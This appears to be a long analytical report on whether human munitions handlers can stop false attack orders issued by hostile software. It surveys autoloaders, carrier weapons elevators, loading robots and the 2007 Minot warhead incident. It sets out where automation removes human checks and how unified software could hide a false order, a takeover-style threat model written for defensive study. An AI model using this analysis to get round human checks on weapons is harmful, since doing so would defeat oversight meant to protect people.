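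An autoloader does the work of the soldiers who load the gun, but the remaining crew could still refuse to drive to the firing position or to shoot. Howitzer loaders receive little information about the target, so replacing them removes few well-informed witnesses, though it does reduce the number of people an attacker would need to deceive. Rider reports that the Picatinny team saw the autoloader as a step towards guns that could fire with no soldiers in the vehicle. The people who filled the magazine would then be the last to handle the ammunition, and they might be some distance away when the gun fired.

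### Guns on warships

Naval guns have been automatic for much longer, and most modern designs have nobody in the turret. The American Mark 45, a five-inch gun on the front of cruisers and destroyers, fires from a 20-round drum, which it empties in one minute at its top rate of 20 rounds a minute. To keep it firing, sailors below deck have to load more shells and charges by hand. Italy's widely exported 76 mm gun holds 80 rounds ready to fire and shoots at least 80 a minute, so it also empties its magazine in about a minute.

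A ship has far more room than a truck, so designers can extend automated loading down into the main magazine. Britain's new Type 26 frigates are to have a version of the Mark 45 with automated ammunition handling below the gun. In a more ambitious design, the US Navy gave each of its three Zumwalt-class destroyers two 155 mm guns, each with an automated store of about 300 rounds. At ten rounds a minute, one gun could have fired for half an hour without a sailor handling a shell.

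The Zumwalt guns never fired in combat, so their magazines were never tested in war. The guns needed a special guided shell, and the Navy stopped buying it in 2016 because cutting the class from 32 ships to three had pushed the price of each shell to about $800,000. The Navy has since been replacing the guns with launch tubes for hypersonic missiles. The US Army's howitzers have a similar history.

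Naval guns mostly weaken the barrier argument's second premise, that the remaining steps need people. A Mark 45 needs sailors in the magazine after a minute of firing, but a gun with a fully automated store may not need them until the ship has fired most of its shells. Both guns still depend on a crew to sail the ship within range, which is only about 24 kilometres for a five-inch gun firing ordinary shells.

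### Lifts that carry bombs on aircraft carriers

Automation on aircraft carriers helps lift weapons towards the flight deck but does not load them onto aircraft. USS Gerald R. Ford, the first of a new class of American carriers, has 11 advanced weapons elevators that raise bombs and missiles from the magazines. Electromagnetic motors, rather than cables, drive the elevators. The Navy says that each can carry up to 24,000 pounds at 150 feet a minute, compared with 10,500 pounds at 100 feet a minute on the older Nimitz class.

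Sailors still do the work at both ends of the lift, assembling the bombs below, pushing them on wheeled skids and attaching them to the aircraft. Deck crews sometimes lift a 500-pound bomb into place by hand, using a bar screwed into its nose. Faster lifts could let a carrier launch more strikes in a day without removing any group of handlers from the chain. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, says the Ford design needs about 15 per cent fewer crew, but that reduction is for the ship as a whole.

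The elevators also show that this kind of machinery can fail badly. None of the 11 worked when the Navy accepted the ship in 2017, according to The Maritime Executive's *Future Ford-Class Carrier Orders May Be at Risk*, which attributes this to the Navy installing new systems before fully testing them. DOT&E's 2018 annual report found "poor or unknown reliability" in the elevators and other systems critical for flying, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds CVN-78 Timeline Risk In ‘Poor Or Unknown Reliability’*. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Ford (CVN-78) Class Aircraft Carrier* notes that unfinished work on the elevators delayed the ship's first deployment. The last elevator was not certified until 2021, according to The Maritime Executive's *Further 20-Month Delivery Delay for Carrier John F. Kennedy*.

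Shephard Media's *How the USS Gerald R Ford’s new tech is proving the critics*, written during the ship's first deployment, reports that the elevators were still missing their reliability targets after certification, according to the tester's latest annual report. The article nonetheless argues that the new systems were proving useful. In fiscal 2023 the ship conducted almost as many flight operations as in the previous five years combined, according to DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier*.

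Delivery of the second ship, USS John F. Kennedy, has also slipped, by two years to fiscal 2027, and DOT&E lists slow installation of the elevators among several causes. Tran reports for the Navy that the builder still had four elevators to complete when the ship passed its acceptance trials in 2026.

A broken elevator is a poor safeguard. It keeps bombs from reaching aircraft, as a refusal to load them would, but it would also stop a legitimate strike, and the Navy is working hard to fix the problem. Unreliable machinery does protect in another way, because it keeps trained people nearby. To use a carrier's bombs for more than a day or two, software would need sailors to repair the elevators as well as sailors to load the aircraft.

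### The US Army's attempts to automate its howitzers

The US Army has been trying for more than thirty years to replace the M109, which entered service in the 1960s. In 1994 it began work on the Crusader, which was to have a fully automated gun and a crew of three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Self-Propelled Howitzer Modernization (SPH-M) Program* (2026), Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cancelled the Crusader in 2002 because he thought future threats did not require it. Work on a second automated gun, the Non-Line-of-Sight Cannon, ended in 2009 when his successor Robert Gates restructured the larger vehicle programme it belonged to.

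The third attempt was Extended Range Cannon Artillery (ERCA), which put a nine-metre barrel on an M109A7 chassis. The Army planned to extend the gun's range first and then speed up its firing with the Picatinny autoloader. Lee told Rider that the autoloader could fire two to three times faster than a crew, within limits such as barrel overheating.

The project's leader gave that figure in an article by the arsenal's own press office. Since the M109A7's best rate is four rounds a minute, it would mean eight to twelve. The only test rate Rider reports is seven a minute, or 1.75 times the crew's best, which the simpler autoloader reached in a burst of five dummy shells at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in June 2019. The more capable version fired several rounds at Picatinny in December 2020, but Rider gives neither a rate for those tests nor a count of jams. The claimed rate may well have been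 achievable, since other countries' automated howitzers advertise eight or more rounds a minute, but the published test results don't show it.

The Army ended ERCA in April 2024. The gun had hit a target 70 kilometres away, but its barrel wore out after relatively few rounds. The Congressional Research Service does not blame the autoloader for any of the three cancellations. The Army dropped each autoloader because it cancelled the gun that carried it, so the long delay is weak evidence of whether automatic loading works.

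After a study that favoured more autonomous artillery, the U.S. Army decided to buy an existing gun. It paid five companies to demonstrate their guns in late 2024 and then ran a competition. On 18 August 2026 it chose the K9 Mobile Howitzer, a wheeled version of the K9 from the South Korean company Hanwha. The Army's *Army selects Mobile Tactical Cannon prototype system to advance Fires modernization* (2026) describes an agreement worth up to $262.9 million for six prototypes, with an option for 12 more. The Army ordered three of those 12 on 24 September, according to Defense Daily's *Army Orders Three More K9 Mobile Howitzer Prototypes*. It had received the first prototype by early October, according to Military Times' *US Army gets first mobile cannon to replace M777 howitzer, officials say* (2026).

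*South Korea's Highly Mobile 155mm Artillery System Wins U.S. Army Howitzer Contract* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the gun carries 40 rounds and that a K10 resupply vehicle can refill it in the field. The U.S. Army has not yet decided to put the gun into service, and soldiers will first test its performance and reliability. Hanwha expects a production contract in late 2028, perhaps for 24 guns and 24 resupply vehicles, and Army leaders want a version ready for units by 2031.

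If the new gun passes, it will replace some of the Army's M777s, towed howitzers that crews load entirely by hand. This replacement does not cover the M109A7. The Army also asked companies for a tracked gun in late August and hopes to choose one by July 2027, Defense Daily reports.

BAE Systems, which makes the M109A7 Paladin, is still receiving orders. It won one for $473 million in January 2026 and another for $535 million in May. Work on the second will run through 2029, according to Wasserbly's *US Army orders more Paladin howitzers, but seeks to end production*. But the Army's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes no new M109A7s. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a House subcommittee in April that the Paladin takes 15 minutes to get into position, and that a newer gun could do it in 40 seconds. BAE disputed this in a statement to Breaking Defense, saying that the Paladin meets the Army's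 requirement to fire within three minutes of receiving a mission (*Army asks lawmakers to back production halt to Paladin line*, 2026).

Congress may keep the production line open anyway. Appropriators have proposed adding $577 million for the howitzer, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Appropriators look to add $577 million to Army howitzer request*. The Army received $715 million for 40 howitzers in fiscal 2026, so the extra money would buy about 32 more at that price.

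### Automated howitzers in other armies

Other armies already use or have ordered guns that load both shell and charge by machine. The table compares them with partly automated and hand-loaded guns. Crew sizes can vary with how an army organises its units.

| Howitzer | Developed in | Crew | What the machine does | Rounds on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M777 (towed) | Britain | about 8 | nothing | none |
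| M109A7 | United States | 4 | rams the shell | 42 shells |
| K9, original tracked version | South Korea | 5 | loads the shell | 48 |
| PzH 2000 | Germany | 5 | loads the shell | 60 |
| Archer | Sweden | 3 or 4 | loads shell and charge | 21 |
| Sigma 155 | Israel | 3 | loads shell and charge | 40 |
| RCH 155 | Germany | 2 | loads shell and charge | 30 |

Sweden's Archer has been in service for about a decade, and Ukraine has used it in combat. Israel accepted its first Sigmas in December 2025 and fired them in combat in southern Lebanon the following April. Britain signed a contract worth nearly £1 billion for 72 RCH 155s (remote-controlled howitzers) on 30 April 2026, according to Fiorenza (2026), in *OCCAR orders 72 RCH 155 SPHs for British Army*.

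Armies buy guns with autoloaders partly to protect their crews. Drones and radars find a firing gun quickly, so a crew is safer if it can shoot and leave without stepping outside. Many armies are also short of soldiers, and these guns need smaller crews. Neither reason involves putting guns under software control, but the effect on the barrier created by human loading is the same as if it did.

Autoloaders have spread steadily in tanks and naval guns for half a century. They have spread more slowly in howitzers because the propellant charge varies, although orders from the past few years suggest that adoption is speeding up. Progress in the United States has been halting, with three guns cancelled and a fourth still in trials, but the country may now go straight from the hand-loaded M777 to a gun with a mechanical magazine. If the new gun needs three people, as the Sigma does, a battalion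 of 18 guns could fire with 54 soldiers at the guns instead of about 144. The new gun is unlikely to reach many units before 2031, and the M109A7s now on order will need people to load every shot for years after that.

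## Robots that carry and load munitions

An autoloader works only until its magazine is empty, and people still do most of the refilling. Robots that move munitions between the store and the weapon could take over that work and much of the rest of the handling chain. The barrier argument's second premise, that the remaining steps need people, would then be false for far more weapons than it is today. So far, developers have made the most progress on robots that carry ammunition and the least on robots that load it.

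### Tools, remote control and machines that work alone

Machines that handle munitions differ in how much human control they need. A powered tool supplies force while someone beside it controls the work. A remotely driven machine has an operator who stands farther away but still chooses each movement. An autonomous machine completes an assigned task, such as moving a shell from a rack to a gun, without further control.

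A powered tool may shorten the job or reduce the crew, but someone still has to work beside the bomb and can refuse to continue. A remote operator can also refuse, but this protects against hostile software only if the software cannot send commands over the same link. A machine that works without an operator needs only an instruction to start, though people still have to charge it, repair it and bring it munitions.

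| Machine | Level | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Motor kit for the B-52's existing bomb loader | powered tool | trial, July 2026 |
| K10 ammunition carrier for howitzers | powered machinery, crew on board | in service in South Korea |
| MHU-TSX loader for bombers | remotely driven, with an unaided option | trial of a prototype, 2021 |
| XCL loader for cargo aircraft | remotely driven, by cable | demonstration, 2026 |
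| Ukrainian ground robots that carry supplies | mostly remotely driven | in service |
| Robot arms for howitzer shells | one designed to work unaided, the other unclear | prototypes, 2021–22 |
| US Army vehicles for infantry resupply | intended to drive themselves | companies chosen to build prototypes, 2026 |
| Docking system for drone cargo pods | unaided | demonstration, 2026 |
| Phantom MK-1 humanoid | unclear | trial in Ukraine, 2026 |
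| Resupply system for the US Army's new howitzer | undecided | concept, 2026 |

### Loading aircraft

The US Air Force has tried a robotic loader, the MHU-TSX, on its bombers. The Wyoming company Square One Systems Design began developing it in 2019. The War Zone's *The Air Force Is Testing Robotic Loaders To Mount Hypersonic Missiles* describes a prototype that airmen tried at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana in September 2021. People steered it with a controller. One photograph from the trial shows them preparing to move an empty missile pylon, the frame that holds missiles under a wing.

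Bob Viola, director of engineering at the manufacturer, Square One, said that an optional add-on sensor package would let the machine work with "a high degree of autonomy", leaving people only to supervise. The trial was mainly meant to collect airmen's comments on an early design, which the Air Force expected to revise.

The MHU-TSX does not appear to have entered service since. In July 2026 Barksdale was testing something much simpler, a remote-controlled motor that replaces a hand wrench on the B-52's existing hydraulic loader. The motor is a powered tool despite the remote control, because it changes one step and the crew still do the rest beside the aircraft. According to the Cyber Innovation Center, an undergraduate began the design in 2025 by making digital models of the loader, so the idea took about a year to reach a bomber base. The Air Force has not yet decided whether to issue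 the kit.

In May 2026, the manufacturer Stratom (2026) announced that it had demonstrated the XCL, a remote-controlled tracked loader for C-130 transport aircraft at rough airfields. The machine weighs less than 5,000 pounds and can move 10,000 pounds, several times the weight of the bombs that fighters usually carry. However, placing a pallet on a flat cargo floor takes much less precision than fitting a bomb to a rack. Stratom says that the prototype met or exceeded all its objectives and that three more units are interested, but the company is still looking for money to develop it further.

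The XCL's operator controls it through a cable, which helps keep radio emissions low and makes the machine harder for an enemy to detect. A cable would also suit a weapons loader that had to resist hostile software, because the operator has to stay close and the machine's movements do not depend on a radio link that someone else could take over.

### Feeding howitzers

Artillery crews have a strong reason to want robots. In the U.S. Army's *Industry employees learn how the Army does resupply*, an officer says that soldiers lift every 100-pound shell by hand at least five times before it is fired. A full load of 40 shells for the Army's new wheeled howitzer would therefore take at least 200 lifts, totalling about nine tonnes, and an autoloader removes only the lifts at the gun.

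In January 2020 the Army gave six companies $150,000 each to spend 12 weeks developing ideas for what it called Field Artillery Autonomous Resupply. Breaking Defense lists five functions that the project covered:

- robots at a supply depot, to move shells from crates and pallets to an ammunition vehicle or directly to the gun
- small ground vehicles or drones, to carry at least 150 pounds (one shell and its packaging) to a gun a kilometre or more away
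- machinery inside the howitzer, to load it and prepare the propellant
- exoskeletons, frames that soldiers wear to make lifting less tiring
- command systems, to coordinate deliveries while an enemy jams GPS and radio

The five proposals ranged from powered tools, such as some of the exoskeletons, to depot robots that might work unaided. All were still concepts when the 12 weeks ended. Defense Daily reports that the companies proposed modular robot arms, automated supply chains and an ammunition management system, and that the Army planned to look for uses for them in future weapon programmes. This was close to the minimum aim stated in the Army Applications Laboratory's *The Field Artillery Autonomous Resupply [FAAR] Cohort*, which was to inform later requirements.

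One of the six companies, Apptronik of Texas, later built a robot arm. Cox (2021), in *Army Eyes Autonomous Robotic Arm to Rapidly Resupply its Futuristic Long-Range Howitzer*, describes a plan to mount two of these arms on the M992A3, a tracked ammunition carrier that holds 90 rounds. The arms would first load the carrier, which soldiers did entirely by hand, and then pass shells to the gun without a person controlling them. MilitarySpot reported that Apptronik planned to lift inert shells at a demonstration in April 2021 and show soldiers the manual controls they could use if the automatic ones failed.

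A second company, Sarcos, designed an arm to move shells from a rack to the gun's loader. ASDNews' *Sarcos Defense Awarded $1M Contract by US Army* (2022) reports that the contract was to test whether the arm could withstand shock, vibration, extreme temperatures, humidity, sand and dust.

Both companies were designing for Extended Range Cannon Artillery, the long-barrelled howitzer that the Army cancelled in 2024. Neither arm is publicly known to have reached an artillery unit since. The M992A3 also serves the M109A7, so Apptronik's arms could in principle have been used with that howitzer instead. As with the Army's autoloaders, the gun's cancellation is poor evidence of whether the arms worked.

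The Army began another attempt in spring 2026, when it asked companies for a way to transport 155 mm ammunition and deliver it to the new wheeled howitzer. Defense Daily's *Army Seeking Upgraded, Adaptable Ammo Resupply Capability For Future Howitzer* reports that the Army wants to replace "unreliable" older equipment, transfer ammunition faster and reduce soldiers' fatigue. The U.S. Army's *Mobile Tactical Cannon (MTC) Resupply Capability*, the notice to companies, set a deadline of 29 May and allowed the Army to fund several prototypes or none. The Army doesn't appear to have announced a winner.

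The K10 is an obvious candidate, since the South Korean maker of the new howitzer already sells it as the gun's companion vehicle. The US Army tested one at Yuma in September 2022, according to Shephard Media's *US Army tests Hanwha K9 SPH and K10 ARV*. Army Recognition puts a full reload of the original 48-round K9 at about 18 minutes. At top speed, the K10's conveyor could move that many shells in four minutes, so lining up the vehicles and transferring the propellant charges may take much of the reload time. The crew operate the conveyor from inside the vehicle, so they avoid the lifting but stay with the ammunition.

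### Carrying ammunition to the front

Ukraine uses robots to carry ammunition on a large scale. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* reports that ground robots took part in more than 7,000 operations in January 2026, most of them to deliver supplies such as ammunition, weapons and food. Small Wars Journal reports that robots handle roughly 80 per cent of front-line logistics and that the defence ministry wants them to handle all of it.

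The two figures are hard to reconcile. Seven thousand operations in a month is about 226 a day, which seems far too few to deliver 80 per cent of the supplies to a front some 1,000 kilometres long. The 80 per cent figure may cover only the last and most dangerous stretch of the route, or only the units with the most robots.

People drive most of these robots remotely, and Small Wars Journal reports that this is harder to learn than it looks. The robot keeps a driver off a road that enemy drones monitor, but soldiers at one end still put the ammunition on the robot, and soldiers at the other take it off and load their weapons.

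*U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) reports that in August the US Army chose six companies to build "production-ready" prototypes of autonomous vehicles that resupply infantry and evacuate the wounded. The Army is also automating requests for ammunition. *Small unit resupply to streamline Soldier reengagement on the battlefield* (Barth, 2026) describes a system that tracks how much ammunition a unit has used and detects when it needs more. Infantry tried the system at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in December 2025.

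If the Army connected the two systems, software could request ammunition and a vehicle could deliver it without a person asking for it. People would still fill the vehicle and load the weapons. But the person filling the vehicle would be responding to a computer's request, and could no longer judge it by asking the sergeant who would otherwise have made it.

### Docks that change a drone's load

A drone that drops its munition and flies home needs a new munition before it can attack again. At present a soldier attaches it. Automated payload exchange would let the drone land at a dock, or hover over one, and pick up its next munition by itself.

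The closest public example is a drone system that carries cargo. In June 2026, TB2 Aerospace (2026) announced a demonstration for a US Air Force base-defence unit at a university airfield in Colorado. Drones fitted with TB2's docking system carried 22-pound pods to capture points around the airfield. TB2 says the system lets a drone find, identify, capture and recover a payload without human involvement, and the company's chief executive lists ammunition among the possible loads.

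A drone carrying ammunition in a cargo pod can only deliver it. To rearm a drone, a dock would also have to connect the munition's release mechanism and, for many designs, its fuze. A standard connector like the one the Army's Armaments Center is developing would make this easier. A dock that could rearm drones would work like an automated magazine on the ground. If it held ten munitions, one drone could attack ten times after the last soldier had left. TB2's demonstration fell short of rearming a drone, and the only account of the demonstration comes from the company.

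### Humanoids and live munitions

No published account from 2026 seems to describe a robot arm or a humanoid loading live munitions onto a weapon. A military could have tested this in secret, but companies in this field tend to advertise even small successes.

The closest publicly known attempt involves the Phantom MK-1, a humanoid robot made by the American startup Foundation Future Industries. Semafor reports that the company has a $24 million deal with the Pentagon and that its robots can inspect and transport weapons. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* describes a trial in Ukraine, which received two of the robots in February 2026 and used them mainly for logistics in dangerous areas.

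The MK-1 can carry about 20 kilograms, less than half the weight of a 155 mm shell. According to the company, its successor should carry twice as much, which is still slightly less than the weight of one shell. The MK-1 is also not waterproof. Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, summarising a BBC report, says that it cannot get up after a fall and that its hands lack the strength and dexterity for demanding work. Its inability to get up would make it a poor choice for carrying fuzed ammunition.

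The US Army is still assessing what humanoid robots can do. *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025) describes a contest with up to $490,000 in prizes and up to $1.25 million for later work, which is very little by the standards of weapons development. The schedule for the contest's final event, in Virginia in September 2026, lists nine entrants and no munitions loading (NCMS, *Joint Summit Robotics in Sustainment 9*).

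### Why the work resists automation

A robot's weight is partly an engineering limit that better software cannot remove. Jeff Cardenas, a co-founder of Apptronik, told Cox that an industrial robot arm typically weighs ten times what it can lift. At that ratio, an arm would weigh about 1,000 pounds to lift a 100-pound shell and about 20,000 pounds to lift a 2,000-pound bomb. A factory can bolt such an arm to the floor, but an air force could not easily fly it to a small airfield. Apptronik's lighter design shows that the ratio can improve greatly for shells. For bombs, a machine that lifts from below, like a lift truck, avoids most of the problem.

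Space is also limited. Janes reports that Army engineers had to cut the capacity of one howitzer autoloader from 31 rounds to 23 to fit it in the vehicle. Batteries and waterproofing impose similar limits, which engineers can probably overcome with time and money.

Better robot control would help most with fitting the weapon to the aircraft. A loader has to align a heavy bomb precisely with a rack, and the aircraft and the lift truck may be at different angles. The War Zone points out that the small airfields the Air Force expects to use in a war are unlikely to be perfectly flat. A practised crew corrects for the slope by watching the gap and nudging the bomb. A robot with good cameras and force sensors might learn to do the same.

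Tests of robotic refuelling suggest that robots are still far from being able to load munitions. Refuelling should be easier to automate, because a hose is light and the nozzle always fits the same kind of opening. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports on a robot that approaches a parked aircraft and connects a fuel nozzle. The robot was remotely controlled, the aircraft was a mock-up of an F-35, and no fuel flowed in either of the two tests.

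Better control would also help robots cope with the variety of munitions. A machine at a depot has to open different crates, and one on a flight line has to grip bombs and missiles of many shapes without damaging fins or seekers. Robots that learn from examples need a great many of them. Steckler points out that a dataset from Waymo, the self-driving car company, contains 500,000 hours of driving, and that nothing similar exists for military settings. Examples may be easier to collect for handling than for combat, because load crews practise the same tasks all year and an air force could record them.

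Faults are harder for robots to handle. A person fitting a bomb may see a bent fin or a frayed cable, or feel that a latch has not quite closed. Cameras and sensors could catch many such faults, but the rarest faults have the fewest examples to learn from. The robot could also jam with a bomb half raised. An executive at a company that builds uncrewed ships described a similar problem to Steckler. A ship's crew can clear a seagull out of an engine intake, but the solution is less obvious when nobody is aboard. A base with robotic loaders would therefore still have reason to keep people who know how to load by hand, and they could notice other things as well.

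Explosive-safety rules require users to show, before a machine handles live munitions, that heat, sparks, radio energy or a dropped load will not set the munitions off. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Innovative solutions to boost munitions outload capability* describes trials in early 2026 at Kineton, the largest munitions depot in Western Europe. One project tested satellite links, 4G and Wi-Fi in places such as explosives warehouses, where rules normally restrict digital signals. The other two tested faster ways to pack shipping containers and reviewed the policies that hold back new methods. None of the projects used robots, and the depot is probably years from letting robots move munitions, since it is still testing Wi-Fi for stock records.

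Better control software would not change these rules, but it might make some easier to meet. A robot that worked unaided could use an onboard computer, so it would not need a constant radio link. The rule that as few people as possible should be near explosives is also a reason to use robots.

Robots face fewer of these difficulties in munitions factories, where a production line repeats one task indoors on a level floor. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises a US provision that would have the Army expand robotic automation in the munitions plants it owns. Success in those plants would be weak evidence that robots could do the same work in the mud beside a howitzer.

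### What speeds automation up and what slows it down

Dispersal is one of the main reasons the Air Force wants robotic loaders. Its doctrine of Agile Combat Employment spreads aircraft over many small airfields so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at a few large bases, but this uses loading crews inefficiently. In theory, one three-person crew at a single base could load F-35s for 24 sorties in a day. Spreading those sorties over six airfields would require six crews, or 18 people, and each crew would load for less than two hours.

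In this example, a robot that let two people do the work of three would remove the need for six loaders, along with their food, shelter and seats on transport aircraft. Until such robots arrive, dispersal makes the barrier slightly stronger, because six separate crews would have to accept a false order. But dispersal also leaves each crew with fewer colleagues to consult.

Shortages of soldiers also push armies towards robots, as does the strain of lifting shells, which injures and exhausts the people who do it.

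Steckler explains why the US military may nonetheless be slow to adopt such machines. His case study is autonomous drones, so it applies to loaders only by analogy. Testing is one cause of delay. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 and flew it the next year, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. If the Army signed a contract in 2026 for a robot to resupply the new howitzer, and the robot also took seven years, it would be ready in 2033, two years after Army leaders want the howitzer in units. A machine that stays on the ground should be easier to approve than a helicopter, but this one would have to pick up live shells, which few helicopters do.

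Culture and integration slow the adoption of a machine even after it has passed its tests. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache attack helicopters with an older drone called the Shadow, and it continued until 2025 even though some units had begun leaving their Shadows behind. In 2024 a warship captain who was unsure about using an AI software update in combat delayed installing it during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen. A load crew might be similarly unsure about a robot holding a bomb under their aircraft.

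Rules on autonomous weapons are unlikely to delay robots that load munitions. In 2020 Breaking Defense expected autonomous supply machines to arrive much sooner than autonomous weapons, partly because supply machines do not have to tell friend from foe and partly because Pentagon policy requires human control of lethal force. The forecast looks about half right, since robots carry a great deal of ammunition in Ukraine, but mostly under remote control. The Army has shown a robot launching 18 drones in what it called an autonomous attack, but has shown nothing comparable for loading them.

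The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as Steckler quotes it, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A machine that only moves a bomb from storage to an aircraft's wing does not use force, so the directive probably does not require a person to be present. A government that wanted to keep human handlers as a check on false orders would need a separate rule.

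A large war could quickly speed up the adoption of these robots. Steckler expects that a total war against an equal opponent would reduce most of the barriers to military AI. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and it can accept the risk because a cheap system that fails is easy to abandon. That reasoning applies much better to a robot that carries crates than to one that loads bombers, where one bad failure could destroy the aircraft and kill the people around it. In a long war, robots would therefore probably replace people first on supply routes and last in loading bombers.

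## Whether handlers would notice or refuse an illegitimate order

People will probably go on loading bombers by hand for years, but they will stop a false order only if they recognise it (the barrier argument's third premise) and then refuse it without being quickly replaced (the fourth). Crews that believe a false order is genuine have no reason to refuse it, and even those that suspect it is false may load the bombs anyway, because refusing is risky and they could be wrong.

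The best-documented evidence on whether handlers would notice comes from a 2007 accident in which American airmen unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads across the country. Evidence on whether they would refuse comes from other events, in which workers knew what they were handling and objected.

### Six warheads that nobody missed

In 2007 the US Air Force was retiring its AGM-129 cruise missiles and flying them on B-52 bombers from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Crews at Minot were supposed to replace the nuclear warheads with harmless weights before the missiles left. Each bomber carried twelve missiles, six on a pylon under each wing. Minot had already sent more than 200 missiles, and its crews knew the routine by heart, according to *How warheads made an unplanned flight*, a Washington Post report carried by the Los Angeles Times.

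Major General Douglas Raaberg led the Air Force's investigation and interviewed more than 70 witnesses. His *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* traces the mistake to a change of plan in mid-August. Supervisors swapped one of the two pylons due to fly on 30 August for another whose parts would expire sooner. The maintenance shop prepared the replacement, and the original stayed in its shelter with six live warheads. But the shop chiefs ran their meetings from slides that a very junior airman had prepared, which still listed the original pylon.

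Accounts conflict over which document was wrong. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) that the movement plan showed the swap but the documents for daily work did not. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) reports the reverse. Raaberg's report calls the formal schedule correct in one passage and wrong in another. Whichever account is right, an airman who checked his instructions against a schedule could have found one that matched.

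The shop chiefs had a chance to catch the error on 23 August, when they reviewed the coming week's work. They hurried to finish before a scheduled power cut, and nobody noticed that the listed pylon had never been through the maintenance bay. One of them wrote its number in his notes and copied it onto a whiteboard.

At 8.49 on the morning of 29 August, a handling team opened the shelter that held the live missiles. The team was required first to shine a torch through a small window in every missile and read the label on the payload, which the Defense Science Board says should take about 45 minutes. The team had the pylon outside by 9.12.

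The pylon also lacked the paper signs that marked the other one as ready for the flight. Minot had once used several placards and a ring of orange cones for this, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008) reports that the practice had dwindled to a sheet of paper. The tow driver should have checked the payload again before connecting the trailer but did not.

One person, the chief of the maintenance bay, did object. While the team was at the shelters, the assistant head of the handling section rang her to confirm which pylons were moving, and she told him that one of them had not been through her shop and was not ready. He could not find that pylon on a schedule on a shared computer drive and rang the handling team, whose leader told him that he was reading the wrong schedule. Another schedule and the notes on the whiteboard seemed to settle the matter, and he never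 called her back. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move if he had called back.

The munitions control centre then approved the move to the aircraft. Its tracking software correctly showed that the pylon held warheads, but the controller did not open the record. He later said nobody had trained him to do so.

At the aircraft, the load crew confirmed that every missile was in its safe setting. Their instructions did not include checking the payload. According to the Defense Science Board, the aircraft's crew chief should have checked it before accepting the missiles, but nobody followed the procedure at that handover either. The bomber stood on the tarmac overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require. In the morning, a navigator who was supposed to inspect all 12 missiles looked at only one, on the pylon without nuclear warheads.

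The B-52 took off at 8.40 and landed at 11.23 at Barksdale, where it sat for nine hours. At about 8.45 that evening, an airman who had come to help unload it noticed something odd about the missiles on the left wing. The required check with a torch showed a live warhead. The pylon had left its shelter about 35 and a half hours earlier, and nearly 37 hours had passed by the time a supervisor secured the missiles at around ten o'clock.

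### Why so many checks failed together

Raaberg found that the bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, although they could have dropped them in an emergency. In Randolph's *Air Force releases B-52 munitions transfer investigation results*, a general says that the weapons "never left the custody of Airmen". That is accurate, but custody guarantees little, since for a day and a half none of the airmen knew they had the warheads.

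Adding more people to a handling chain protects much less than it seems to if they all rely on the same information. Suppose that five people each have an 80 per cent chance of spotting a wrong pylon, and that their lapses are unrelated. The chance that all five miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about one in 3,000. Now suppose that one time in ten everybody on the base believes that the job is harmless, and that each person who believes this has only a 10 per cent chance of spotting the error. All five would then miss it about once in 17 times. These percentages are invented, but something like the second case happened at Minot. The belief that the missiles were dummies gave each person a reason to skip a check, and the fact that others had apparently finished their checks gave a further reason.

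The airman at Barksdale had been told the same thing about the missiles, but he looked at the missile itself, the one source of information that the mistaken paperwork could not affect. He did not need to suspect a plot or understand the schedule to do this.

Inspections had given little warning. The bomb wing at Minot had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996, though it failed one in 2003. In June 2007 a two-person handling crew failed a surprise test on opening a shelter and checking missiles. The sergeant from that crew was on the team that moved the live pylon two months later. Raaberg called this the only sliver of a trend he could find.

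The Pentagon's Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management linked Minot to another Air Force failure, a 2006 shipment in which Taiwan mistakenly received parts of intercontinental missiles instead of the helicopter batteries it had ordered. Both cases suggest that military handlers will move the wrong item if the paperwork and the routine look right. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many similar movements went correctly.

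Minot is a poor guide to deliberate deception because nobody there was attempting it. The error left several clues, including the missing signs, an accurate computer record and a bay chief who knew the truth, and a capable attacker might leave fewer. But the airmen were careless partly because they thought they were moving dummies. A false order for a nuclear attack would ask for live warheads, and crews who knew this might follow the rules more closely. Doing so would confirm which weapon they had, but they could still be wrong about the purpose of the order.

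### Orders and records on a screen

Minot's schedule was already partly digital in 2007. Each maintenance shop sent in its requirements, and schedulers turned them into slides, a list of jobs and a printed plan. Section heads passed the results to their crews using notebooks and whiteboards. A separate program tracked which payload was in each missile, and another system, DIAMONDS, held the nuclear stockpile accounts. The lieutenant who ran those accounts told Raaberg that he alone, and not his commanders, was held accountable for the warheads.

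This untidy arrangement caused the error, but it also gave the controller a chance to discover it, because the tracking program and the schedule were written separately and could differ. If one piece of software wrote both the loading order and the stock record, it could make them match, and comparing them would not show a handler whether the order was legitimate. The US Army's plan to automate requests for ammunition would be a step toward such a system.

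Raaberg recommended that the Air Force adopt a single munitions control program at every base. This would help prevent honest mistakes, because staff could learn one system properly and inspectors could check it. But if an intruder took over the program, every base that used it would be affected. Two of his other ideas are better suited to this threat because neither depends on a network. He wanted load crews to check the payload before and after loading, and someone to hold a radiation detector to any missile that left the storage area.

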